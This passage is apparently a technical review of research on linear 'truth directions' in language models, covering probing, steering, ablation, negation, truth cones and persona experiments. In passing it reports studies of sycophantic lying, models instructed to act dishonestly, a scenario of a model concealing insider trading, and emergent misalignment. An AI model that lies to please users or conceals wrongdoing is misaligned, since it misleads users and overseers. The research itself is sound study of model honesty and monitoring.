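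Newer models also respond to steering. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) computes truth vectors in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and reports that steering along them reliably flips the output. The vectors come from the last token of a prompt that tells the model to support or refute a statement, so for any one statement, the vector also contains the difference between these two instructions.

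Ying and colleagues separated a general truth direction from directions that are each specific to one kind of truth, and added each direction to the model's activations. The specific directions changed the model's behaviour substantially more than the general one. This suggests that a direction good for monitoring many kinds of truth may not be the one the model relies on for any of them.

### Which models have a consistent direction

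*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a direction found on plain statements also works on their negations, across eight models and six topics. A topic counted as a success if the AUROC on negated statements exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which the direction carried over |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
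| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models, and that earlier failures to generalise were due more to the models than to the probes. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice between a difference of means, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network made little difference. As a control, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same four probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the direction came from the model's training and not from the probes.

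The ranking is convincing, but the threshold for success is low. A direction with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass, and no one would expect ablating it to do much. Bao and colleagues also ran no interventions, and they list the causal question among their limitations. We can learn little from a null ablation result in a 7B model from 2023, because the model may have had no general truth direction to delete.

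### How a linear truth encoding can emerge in training

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model trained only to predict text has a reason to mark statements as true or false, because false statements cluster. Someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most to write next that the Earth is flat. They checked for clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

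They built an artificial language to isolate this incentive. Each text has four parts, a subject and its attribute followed by a second subject and attribute ("capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British"). In a fraction ρ of texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of text it is reading will predict the last attribute better. With many possible attributes, the saving approaches

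−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even a transformer with a single layer can pick up the signal. Once it has memorised the facts, the subject x adds the attribute it predicts to later positions and subtracts a marker for x. The attribute y adds a marker for the subject it belongs to and subtracts y. With all weights equal to 1, the sum is

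(predicted attribute − x) + (matching subject − y)

In a true statement, the predicted attribute is y and the matching subject is x, so all the vectors cancel. In a false statement, four orthogonal vectors remain, and their sum has length 2.

That is a difference in length, and a linear probe can only detect a difference along a direction. The false statements surround the true ones, so no plane can separate them. The layer's normalisation step makes them separable by dividing each vector by its length. Suppose every vector also has a component of length 1 that is the same for all statements, such as a marker for token position. The whole vector then has length 1 for a true statement and √5 for a false one. After the division, the shared component is 1 for true statements and about 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can read truth from it. The division also scales the scores for the next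 word, which makes the model more confident in its memorised facts after a true statement than after a false one.

This mechanism explains why a truth direction might exist, but it gives less support to the claim that the model uses the direction. In the construction behind the proof, the truth direction is the position marker, which the output matrix does not read. Ablating that direction after the normalisation step would therefore leave every prediction unchanged, even though the model's confidence depends on truth and its activations provably contain a truth direction. A deeper model could have later layers that read the direction.

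In the trained versions, memorisation took about 1,000 batches, and the linear encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500. It appeared even when 99.9% of the texts were true, but never when all of them were. Small transformers trained on English sentences also memorised first and developed the linear encoding later. Pythia-6.9B is an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. Between training steps 3,000 and 143,000, its recall of facts rose from 24% to 88%, and a probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The two increases overlapped, and the researchers found no sign that normalisation created the encoding in this model.

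They also tested Llama-3-8B, where putting two false sentences instead of two true ones before a factual sentence made its correct last word about 4.5 times less probable. Steering the model by adding three times the difference of means at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. A real model is therefore sensitive to false context in the way the theory predicts.

### Reading a null as a failed experiment

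Someone who thinks that one direction carries truth and that the model uses it can explain in several ways why ablating that direction might change nothing.

The experimenter may have ablated at the wrong layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On plain city statements the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4, but up to layer 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. A direction from those layers seems to capture something shallower than truth. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, truth became readable at much later layers than for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues also argue that earlier evidence for a second truth dimension came from a layer where the model was still in transition. Jiang reports that in every pretrained model he ran, probes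 were most accurate at a different layer from the one where deleting the direction did the most damage. Choosing the ablation layer by probe accuracy, as most people do, can therefore miss the layer where ablation has the most effect.

An experimenter can also ablate at the wrong token. Ablating only at the full stop assumes that the model summarizes the statement there, and LLaMA-2-70B showed such a summary for statements about cities but not for translations.

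Alternatively, the direction may be poorly estimated. A direction computed from bare statements may be far from the right one for a prompt that contains other text. Adarsh and colleagues found that truth vectors with and without a relevant passage were nearly at right angles in early layers. The vectors were closer in the middle layers but never coincided, and the angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

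Answering a plain question may not require a judgement of truth. To complete "The capital of France is", a model only has to recall Paris, but to decide whether "The capital of France is Rome" is true, it has to compare Rome with Paris. If the model uses one direction to carry truth, ablating that direction should hurt the second task much more than the first, so finding no effect on plain questions is weak evidence against this view.

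Finally, the measurement may be too weak even with enough statements. If ablation cuts P on true statements from 0.9 to 0.2, the model loses more than three quarters of its margin but still gives the same answers, so an experimenter who only counts answers would record no effect.

Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could excuse almost any result. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) illustrates the problem. It tested 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppressed the true word in favour of a false one. Ablating a truth probe's direction at every position and layer in a band restored the true word on none of them. Ablating the false word's direction across the same band restored the true word on 11, so the choice of site is unlikely to explain the failure. But the truth direction may have been poorly estimated, since the probe was only 77% accurate. It is also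 unclear why ablating a truth direction should restore the true word.

A positive control would narrow the possible explanations for an ablation that has no effect. Suppose adding the direction at given layers and tokens changes the model's answers on a task, but ablating it at the same places on the same task does not. Then a wrong site, a bad estimate of the direction and an unsuitable task are all poor explanations.

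### What steering leaves open about necessity

Ablating a truth direction can leave a model's accuracy unchanged even when steering along that direction works perfectly. Suppose a model's preference for "TRUE" is the sum of two readings, one along the truth direction and one from somewhere else, each worth +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The total is +2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one. Raising the first reading by 2, the normal gap between false and true, moves a false statement's total from −2 to 0, which is an NIE of 0.5. Raising it by 4 moves the total to +2, an NIE of 1. Ablating the first reading sets it to 0 for every statement. The total is then +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, so the model still gets every statement right.

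Marks and Tegmark added the full difference between the class means to every vector in the middle group, which spans several layers. Additions to the residual stream carry forward, so by the last of these layers the total shift was probably several times the normal gap. An NIE of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the model's preference normally passes through the direction. Even if it did, ablation would leave 23% of the margin with the right sign, which is enough for correct answers on easy statements.

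The swapping experiment cannot isolate one direction, because replacing a whole residual stream vector transfers everything that differs between Toronto and Chicago at that point, including truth along any number of directions. It shows only that the location matters. The 70B results complicate even that conclusion, because swapping did not reveal a summary at the end of Spanish translations, yet adding a truth direction to the middle group changed the model's answers about them. The model may respond to a signal there that it does not normally depend on.

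The 2023 experiments show that later layers of LLaMA-2 respond to these directions when the model labels statements in a prompt. Marks and Tegmark never removed a direction while the model ran, so the experiments don't show whether the labeling would fail without it. Their appendix links the difference of means to a theorem about erasing information from activations, but that theorem concerns what linear probes can recover and doesn't establish whether the model needs the direction to label statements.

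An experimenter who removes a truth direction also has to choose what reading to leave in its place. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes an ablation of the direction that determines which language a model writes in. The ablation sets the reading to its average over the data instead of to zero. This choice could matter a good deal for truth. If the average is far from zero, setting every reading to zero pushes all statements towards "true" or all statements towards "false", and any damage might come from that push and not from the missing information.

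## The view that truth is spread over several directions

If a model represents truth along several directions, an experimenter can remove one of them, at the right layers and tokens, and still see the model answer honestly. Researchers usually call this redundancy. The word covers at least three different arrangements. A single ablation should affect them differently, and in one of them it should change the model's answers.

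### Three meanings of redundancy

In the simplest arrangement, the model holds exact copies of one signal. Suppose two orthogonal directions both give a reading of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Ablating one direction leaves the other intact, but ablating the difference of means, d, removes both copies. The class means differ by 2 along each direction, so d points along the diagonal between the two, and the true and false activations lie on that diagonal too. Ablating d also removes both copies if one is weaker or if each has its own noise. Copies inside one residual stream vector can therefore explain a null result from ablating a probe direction that happened to rely on one copy, but not from ablating a well-estimated difference of means. Copies at other token positions or in later layers could survive either ablation.

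Alternatively, the model could use different directions for different kinds of statement, perhaps one for geography and another for arithmetic. Ablating the geography direction should then damage answers about geography but not arithmetic. An experimenter would find no effect if the test statements were of a different kind from those used to compute the direction.

Truth could also occupy a subspace of several dimensions in which every direction affects the model's behaviour. If removing any one direction changes the answers, the directions are not redundant, because the remaining ones don't compensate for the loss. Evidence for such a subspace makes it harder to explain why ablating one direction would have no effect, even though it is also evidence that truth has more than one direction.

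### A second direction, and the problem of negation

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early claim that truth has more than one direction. They used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, to train a separate probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then trained a second probe on that best head, constrained to be at right angles to the first. It also beat chance, and they concluded that truth lies in a subspace and not only in a single direction.

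This is weak evidence, because a second probe can beat chance even when truth has exactly one direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where truth shifts only the first coordinate, the best classifier points along (1, −0.9). The direction at right angles to it, (0.9, 1), still has a component along the first coordinate, so it classifies about 60% of statements correctly.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave a better reason for a second dimension in *Truth Is Universal* (2024), which concerns negation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model is

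activation = mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is what they call the polarity direction. Suppose that t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5). The last column of this table gives each statement's score along t_G + t_P, which is the direction that a difference of means would find from affirmative statements alone:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus the mean | Score along (1, 1.5) |
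|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The direction separates the affirmative statements well but ranks false negated statements above true ones. In general, the gap between true and false negated statements along this direction is 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). So a probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if the two have equal length, and ranks negated statements backwards if t_P is longer. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can ignore the second coordinate and use t_G.

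The name "polarity direction" is a little misleading, since t_P encodes the product τ·p, not whether a statement contains a negation. This product is +1 whenever the statement would be true without any "not". "Paris is not in France" is false, but its core, "Paris is in France", is true, so it scores positively along t_P. One can think of t_P as the truth of the core and t_G as the truth of the whole sentence.

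A model might well compute the core first and apply the negation afterwards. This order would fit the shift from opposed to aligned truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B, where t_P is longer than t_G in early layers, the two are equally long around layer 12, and t_G is longer after that. It would also fit the objection by Poulis and colleagues that the second dimension belongs to layers where the model is still in transition.

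Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured both directions halfway through the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it almost completely reversed the ranking of true and false. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, so the numbers in the table are plausible.

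Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which true and false versions of the same sentence differ most, using a mixture of affirmative and negated sentences without labeling which were which. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. That is expected if t_P is the longer vector, but it means that an experimenter who ablated the dominant direction found in mixed data would mostly be ablating t_P.

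Under the two-dimensional model, an experimenter who cleans up the truth direction but tests the ablation only on plain statements could see no effect. Pooling statements with their negations is a good way to stop text probability from contaminating the direction, and it gives a d that points along t_G. In the table, ablating t_G sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. "Paris is in France" then has an activation of (0, 1.5) and "Paris is in Japan" has (0, −1.5), which is 83% of their original distance apart. If later layers give any positive weight to t_P, the language model can still answer plain statements correctly, but it should get negated ones wrong.

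### Truth cones

Yu and colleagues looked for a whole subspace that changes a model's behaviour, using a method that earlier researchers had developed for refusals. They found what they call a cone, which is the set of all combinations of k orthogonal unit vectors with non-negative weights. A two-dimensional cone, for example, is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular vectors.

They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animal. An optimiser then adjusted the vectors to meet three goals:

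- Adding a vector to the activations for a false statement should make the model say "Yes".
- Ablating it from the activations for a true statement should make the model say "No".
- Ablating it should barely change the next 30 tokens that the model would write in response to unrelated instructions.

They added vectors at one layer but ablated them at every layer and every token. They searched for larger cones at the last token, 60% to 75% of the way through the model, because single directions from there worked best. To check that the inside of a cone works as well as its edges, they tested 64 random mixtures of the vectors.

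Their measure is the share of correctly answered true statements that the model gets wrong after the intervention. The averages, in per cent, were these:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
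| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone flipped almost every answer. The effect on unrelated instructions was small, with an average KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's predictions moved) between 0.026 and 0.045.

Yu and colleagues label the direction in their one-dimensional column as the difference of means, and ablating it flipped at least 98.6% of answers in every model. Ablating other directions in the larger models did much the same. Since the table contains no ablation that failed to change answers, these results do not explain why one would fail. They fit the series arrangement, in which the answer depends on every direction. Suppose a true statement reads +1 along each of five directions and the model answers "Yes" only if the readings total more than 4.5. Removing any one direction lowers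 the total to 4 and changes the answer to "No". Such a model would be unusually fragile, whereas explaining why honesty survives ablation requires a model that can lose a direction and still answer truthfully.

There is also reason to doubt that the cones carry truth. In all these tests, the model answers "Yes" if it treats a statement as true and "No" if it treats it as false, so a direction that controls agreement in general could produce the same results. Such a direction would satisfy all three goals, since few of the unrelated instructions call for a yes or a no. When the experimenters let the models answer freely, some replied "Sí" or "Nein", which shows that the directions are not tied to two English words, but a general agreement direction would have the same effect. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish truth from agreement, because a true statement that the model now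 treats as false should then get a "Yes".

The optimiser could also find vectors whose ablation amounts to steering. If activations have a large component along a vector, and that component is the same for true and false statements, setting it to zero shifts every activation by a constant. The paper reports no matched random control that would show how easily this happens. It does report that the same search failed to find a cone for sentiment, so the method does not succeed for every concept.

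Yu and colleagues cite low cosines between the cones' vectors and the difference of means as evidence that the cones go beyond it. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the others had cosines of about 10⁻⁹. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, so cosines near 10⁻⁹ almost certainly come from how the procedure builds its vectors and are not evidence about where the model keeps truth.

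### Directions for different kinds of statement

A model could have one direction that works for every kind of truth, others that work for several kinds, and others that work for only one. Ying and colleagues call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis and tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional) and adapted 4,000 short descriptions of right and wrong actions for a fifth, ethical kind.

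They also built two sets of lies. The first covers sycophantic lying. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. When the model switched from its original answer to the user's, which happened in 8.5% of cases, they counted the new answer as a lie. For the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, and they labelled it as the lie.

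Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. They did only a little better than chance on sycophantic lying, for which the paper reports an AUROC of about 0.55 in one place and 0.59 to 0.62 in another. Probes on the pretrained Llama models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, reached 0.74. Ying and colleagues infer that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The same drop appeared in two Qwen models only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the finding may depend partly on how they trained the probes.

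The low transfer may have a simpler cause, which is that the model sometimes came to believe its new answer. A model told that a Stanford physics professor disagrees with it has some reason to change its mind. If it does, its new answer is no longer a lie, and a good truth probe should not flag it. The model changed its answer more often when it was unsure of the first one, but both persuasion and flattery would produce this pattern. Ying and colleagues kept only the cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above one half, and then only those where that answer was correct. The two filters gave similar results, but neither rules out persuasion, because a model can defer to an expert even when its first answer was confident or correct.

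A probe trained on pretended dishonesty gave a different pattern, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. Since the labels in its training set are the reverse of literal truth, the low score suggests that the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped, which is evidence for a shared direction.

A single probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, so a general direction exists, even though training a probe on only one kind of statement does not reliably find it.

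#### Peeling off directions one by one

Ying and colleagues searched for other truth directions using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a probe on all the datasets at once, projected its direction out of the stored activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario in which a model conceals insider trading.

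They then removed directions that only some of the datasets share, and trained new probes on each dataset separately. The main text and captions give different totals for the shared directions removed, ranging from 14 to 22. Most of the new probes' directions were accurate on their own dataset and near chance on the others. The same activations therefore contain some directions that separate true from false on all the datasets and others that do so for only one kind of statement.

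A second experiment used LEACE, a form of subspace erasure that makes one property unreadable to any linear probe while changing the activations as little as possible. After truth was erased for one kind of statement, new probes for that kind fell to chance, while new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. However, some of these other probes no longer worked on each other's data. For example, if probes for definitions and logic stop transferring to each other after ethical truth is erased, all three kinds must have shared some directions. An optimisation over all the results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets.

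#### Why a general direction may not matter to the model

The steering experiment used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions with checked answers. For each question, Ying and colleagues compared the log probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along a kind-specific direction raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. On the questions the model was already most confident about, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11.

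These effects are small. A rise of 0.05 makes the right answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and according to the paper, the interventions adjust confidence without reliably flipping answers. The general direction probably had a negative result because it mixes in sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, and none of the test questions involved a user to please.

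Ying and colleagues' suggestion about the general direction matters more for ablation. They suggest that it may be a blend of kind-specific directions, and that a probe can find this blend even though no later layer reads it. Suppose there are k kinds of statement, each with its own direction, and these directions are orthogonal. A statement has a value of +1 or −1 along the direction for its kind and 0 along the rest. The average of the k directions separates true from false for every kind, so it works well as a monitor. Ablating it subtracts only 1/k of a statement's value along the direction for its kind. With five kinds, a later layer that reads the geography direction still gets 0.8 for true geography statements and −0.8 for false ones.

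This is perhaps the most convincing account of how ablating one direction could give a null result when the model uses several. The experimenter trains on diverse data to find a general direction, confirms that it works everywhere, and removes it, but this takes away only a fifth of what the model uses. Ying and colleagues steered Llama but did not ablate any of these directions while it answered questions, so whether it would still behave honestly without the general direction is a guess.

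### Measuring dimensionality in fourteen models

Vicidomini tried to measure how much of the truth signal fits on one direction. The data were pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in a single content word ("The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet"), and the direction was the one along which the two members of a pair differ most. The measure of dimensionality was the difference in AUROC between this axis and a full logistic probe. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the results were these:

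| Statements | Single axis | Full probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts that the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs, from CounterFact and TruthfulQA together | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The paper's interpretation is that truth is close to one-dimensional for facts the model knows, and spreads over several directions when the model doesn't know the facts or the material is mixed. Seven attempts to find a richer structure in the same model, including a second coordinate and a signal distributed across layers, added no more than about 0.02.

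Across fourteen models from six families, all with fewer than four billion parameters, the difference on CounterFact ranged from 0.007 to 0.150. Vicidomini reports that within each family it shrinks as the model gets more of the facts right. The two Llama models fit this pattern, and the Qwen models roughly do, but the other families fit it less well. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B got slightly fewer facts right than its base version (34% against 36%), yet its difference was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). Of the two Granite models, the one that got more facts right had a slightly larger difference.

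The bigger problem is that the measure does not count truth directions, because a trained probe can beat a single axis by cancelling noise even when there is no second truth direction. In the two-coordinate example, d has an AUROC of 0.76 and the best classifier has 0.95. The difference, 0.19, is nearly as large as the one for mixed statements in the table.

How one-dimensional truth looks also depends on where the experimenter reads the activations. Vicidomini ended each sentence with a full stop and read the vector there, so that every sentence had the same last token. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and the average difference across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost perfectly one-dimensional, but only because the identity of that word had leaked into the axis. The axes from the two versions were more than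 60 degrees apart.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly. The study also reports the activations' effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry most of their variation. Its minimum across layers was about 1.06 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 2.6 in Pythia-1.4B. In the two Gemma-2 models it never fell below 60, and at some layers it was over 180. These differences seem at first to show that whether truth is spread over several directions depends on the architecture.

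Zolfaghari treats this as a contrast between models that encode the distinction between honest and dishonest in one direction and models that distribute it over many. But the calculation used all the variation in the activations, including variation from topic and wording. An effective rank near 1 means that one direction has nearly all the variance, and that direction could easily be a single coordinate with very large values that has nothing to do with honesty. A rank of 100 is also compatible with a one-dimensional honesty signal.

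The fine-tuned models also provide little evidence about honest behaviour. A model trained on wrong answers may simply have learned them, and Zolfaghari does not claim that it still represents the right ones. Two versions fine-tuned on random splits of data, with no difference in honesty, were just as easy to tell apart, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00. When the questions were reworded, the honesty direction's AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59. Steering along this direction was inconclusive, partly because steering strongly enough to have an effect often made the models produce repetitive nonsense.

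### When many directions are one signal

Much of the evidence for several truth directions comes from finding another direction that also separates true from false statements. Such directions are easy to find even if truth changes the activations along only one direction, because the activations have thousands of dimensions and are strongly correlated.

A single truth direction can look like several when probes are trained and projected out one after another. Suppose that true and false statements differ only along d, by 10 standard deviations, and that the noise is the same size in every direction. Many planes would separate a limited training set perfectly, so a probe need not point along d. If its cosine with d is 0.5, projecting it out leaves 87% of the gap, because the part of d orthogonal to the probe remains. Suppose each later probe is trained on what is left and has a cosine of 0.5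 with the remainder of d. The first five probes are then orthogonal, with accuracies of about 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 92%, and about half the gap remains after all five are projected out.

For the same reason, the five general directions that Ying and colleagues extracted may all reflect one signal. They note that iterative projection is not an ideal method of erasure and that they chose it to find directions with high accuracy. Their analysis of cosines also shows that two nearly orthogonal probes can give almost the same scores to every statement, so orthogonality is weak evidence that the directions carry different signals.

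Directions that work for one kind of statement and fail for the others are harder to explain away, because they suggest that the shift in activations differs between kinds. If every kind shifted the activations by the same d, a direction with a large gap for one kind would have an equally large gap for the rest, and it could fall to chance on them only if their noise were far greater. However, the shifts may differ for reasons other than truth. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote most of the statements, and its false definitions may contain some cue that its false logic statements lack. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data could contain such spurious features.

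A fairer way to count is to compute one truth direction for each kind of statement and then find how many independent directions are needed to account for them all. By this count, the model of Bürger and co-authors is two-dimensional whichever probe is used, because truth shifts affirmative statements along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P.

Vicidomini comes closest to doing this on a larger scale, with a separate axis for each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or the continent a place is on. The cosines between the axes followed a similar pattern across models, and the agreement was statistically significant in 90 of the 91 model pairs. The main comparisons used different samples of sentences for the two models in a pair, so the noise in any one sample is unlikely to explain the agreement.

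The eigenvalues of these tables of cosines show roughly how much the 33 axes have in common. In every model, the second-largest eigenvalue was only 8% to 37% of the largest, so the relations mostly share one direction, though each departs from it to some extent. A difference of means over many relations should capture most of what they share, which makes it hard to attribute a null result for plain facts in small models to kind-specific directions. That explanation is more plausible where the measured directions diverge most, which so far means negated statements and answers given under pressure from a user.

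## The view that the answer does not depend on what the probe reads

A model may not use any representation of truth when it answers, even if a probe can read truth from its activations. The model may have computed truth for another purpose, such as predicting what an unreliable writer will say next, or truth may correlate with something else the model computed. If the answer doesn't depend on what the probe reads, the model will keep answering honestly even after an experimenter ablates the right direction in the right place. Two other explanations for an ablation having no effect, that the intervention failed or that truth is spread over several directions, both assume that the model uses a representation of truth.

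### A readable quantity with no effect

A network small enough to check by hand proves that this can happen. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe it in an appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The network takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Between input and output it has three units:

| Unit | What it computes | Value for inputs 2, 3 and 4 | Weight in the output |
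|---|---|---|---|
| First | i + j | 5 | 0 |
| Second | i + j + k | 9 | 1 |
| Third | k | 4 | 0 |

A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly. But the output multiplies that unit by zero, so an experimenter can set it to any value and the network will still output 9.

The output still depends on i + j, because raising i by 1 raises the sum by 1, and this information reaches the output through the second unit. A probe that reads all three units could recover i + j without the first by subtracting the third from the second. The same network could therefore illustrate redundancy, since there are two ways to read i + j and deleting one leaves the other. But the first unit would still have no effect on the output if the second stopped working. A model can therefore use information about truth even if it also contains a representation of truth that it does not use. The stronger claim, that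 the answer uses no information about truth, needs separate evidence.

Steering fails in this network too, since setting the first unit to 50 changes nothing. But LLaMA-2 clearly responded when Marks and Tegmark pushed its activations along a truth direction, so the strict version of the view is false for that model and task. A weaker version could still be true, in which later layers respond to the direction but the direction normally contributes little. Suppose that the total push in the steering experiment was five times the normal gap between true and false statements, and that the model responded in proportion. The effect of 0.77 would then mean that the direction normally supplies about 15% of the model's preference, and ablating that share would rarely change an answer.

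Probes can also read information from a trained network that has little to do with its task. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained probes to identify how pairs of matched words were related. For single words, the probes were close to 100% accurate at almost every location. In the lower layers, however, probes could also learn labels that the researchers had assigned to word pairs at random, which suggests that they were memorising the words. Truth probes that transfer to new topics can't be only memorising words. And when Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between inputs, the effects for single words followed similar trends to the probe results, so the network can also use information that probes can read.

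### The scholar of 1500

The most direct evidence for the view is Ghosh's experiment, published on the forum LessWrong on 20 November 2026. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500 and judged falsehoods that people believed at the time. They labelled 3% to 6% of these statements true without the persona and 41% to 89% with it. The readings of a truth probe also moved towards "true" with the persona.

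Up to this point, the probe's readings and the answers are consistent. If the answers depended only on the truth directions, ablating those directions would give the persona and the ordinary model the same readings, and the gap between their answers should close. Instead, the gap shrank by between 0% and 13%. A model that went from calling 5% of the falsehoods true to calling 85% true would still call about 75% true after the largest of these reductions.

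Ghosh concludes that the persona creates some other feature at the position where the model produces its answer, and that this feature is responsible. A truth probe trained at that position did not capture the feature either. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, enough to predict 67% to 88% of their variance, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and when the persona came from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, instead of a prompt.

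A probe can predict a model's answer well even if the answer does not depend on what the probe reads. Suppose the answer depends on one coordinate, and a second coordinate, which the model never uses, has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. A probe on the second coordinate predicts the answer well, but deleting that coordinate does not change the answer.

The result at the answer position is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. After the last layer, a model's preference for the word "true" over "false" is, apart from a normalisation step, the dot product of the vector at the answer position with a fixed vector from the output matrix. Some direction there must therefore carry the whole preference. If a probe direction carries only 1% to 18% of the effect, the probe points in a different direction from that one, as filters often do. This can't rule out that the answer depends on another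 direction that separates true from false.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and has results only for linear probes. The figures come from a forum post, so they deserve less weight than a replicated finding. They also concern a model saying false things in character, and a model may use a different mechanism to evaluate plain statements in its own voice.

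### Role-play that barely moves the probe

Sturgeon and colleagues asked a related question in June 2026 and found a different pattern. They studied 15 personas, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Ten were historical figures such as Darwin, and five were general types from a period. For each persona they wrote 120 statements that the persona would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. All of the statements are false today. For Darwin, the first set includes the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and the second includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

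A system prompt made the model identify as the persona every time, and fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers did so 98% of the time. To test whether this changed more than the model's speech, the researchers had the model state a false claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The model fine-tuned as Darwin first asserted that the aether pervades all of space. When challenged, it began to back down with "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim while staying in character.

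They compared this with two deeper changes. Open Character Training trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and worldview, and then on the character's descriptions of itself. Emergent misalignment is what can happen when researchers train a model on narrow bad material, such as harmful medical advice, and it becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. The probe scale below runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones:

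| Change to Llama-3.3-70B | Shift in probe reading | Stands by the false claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
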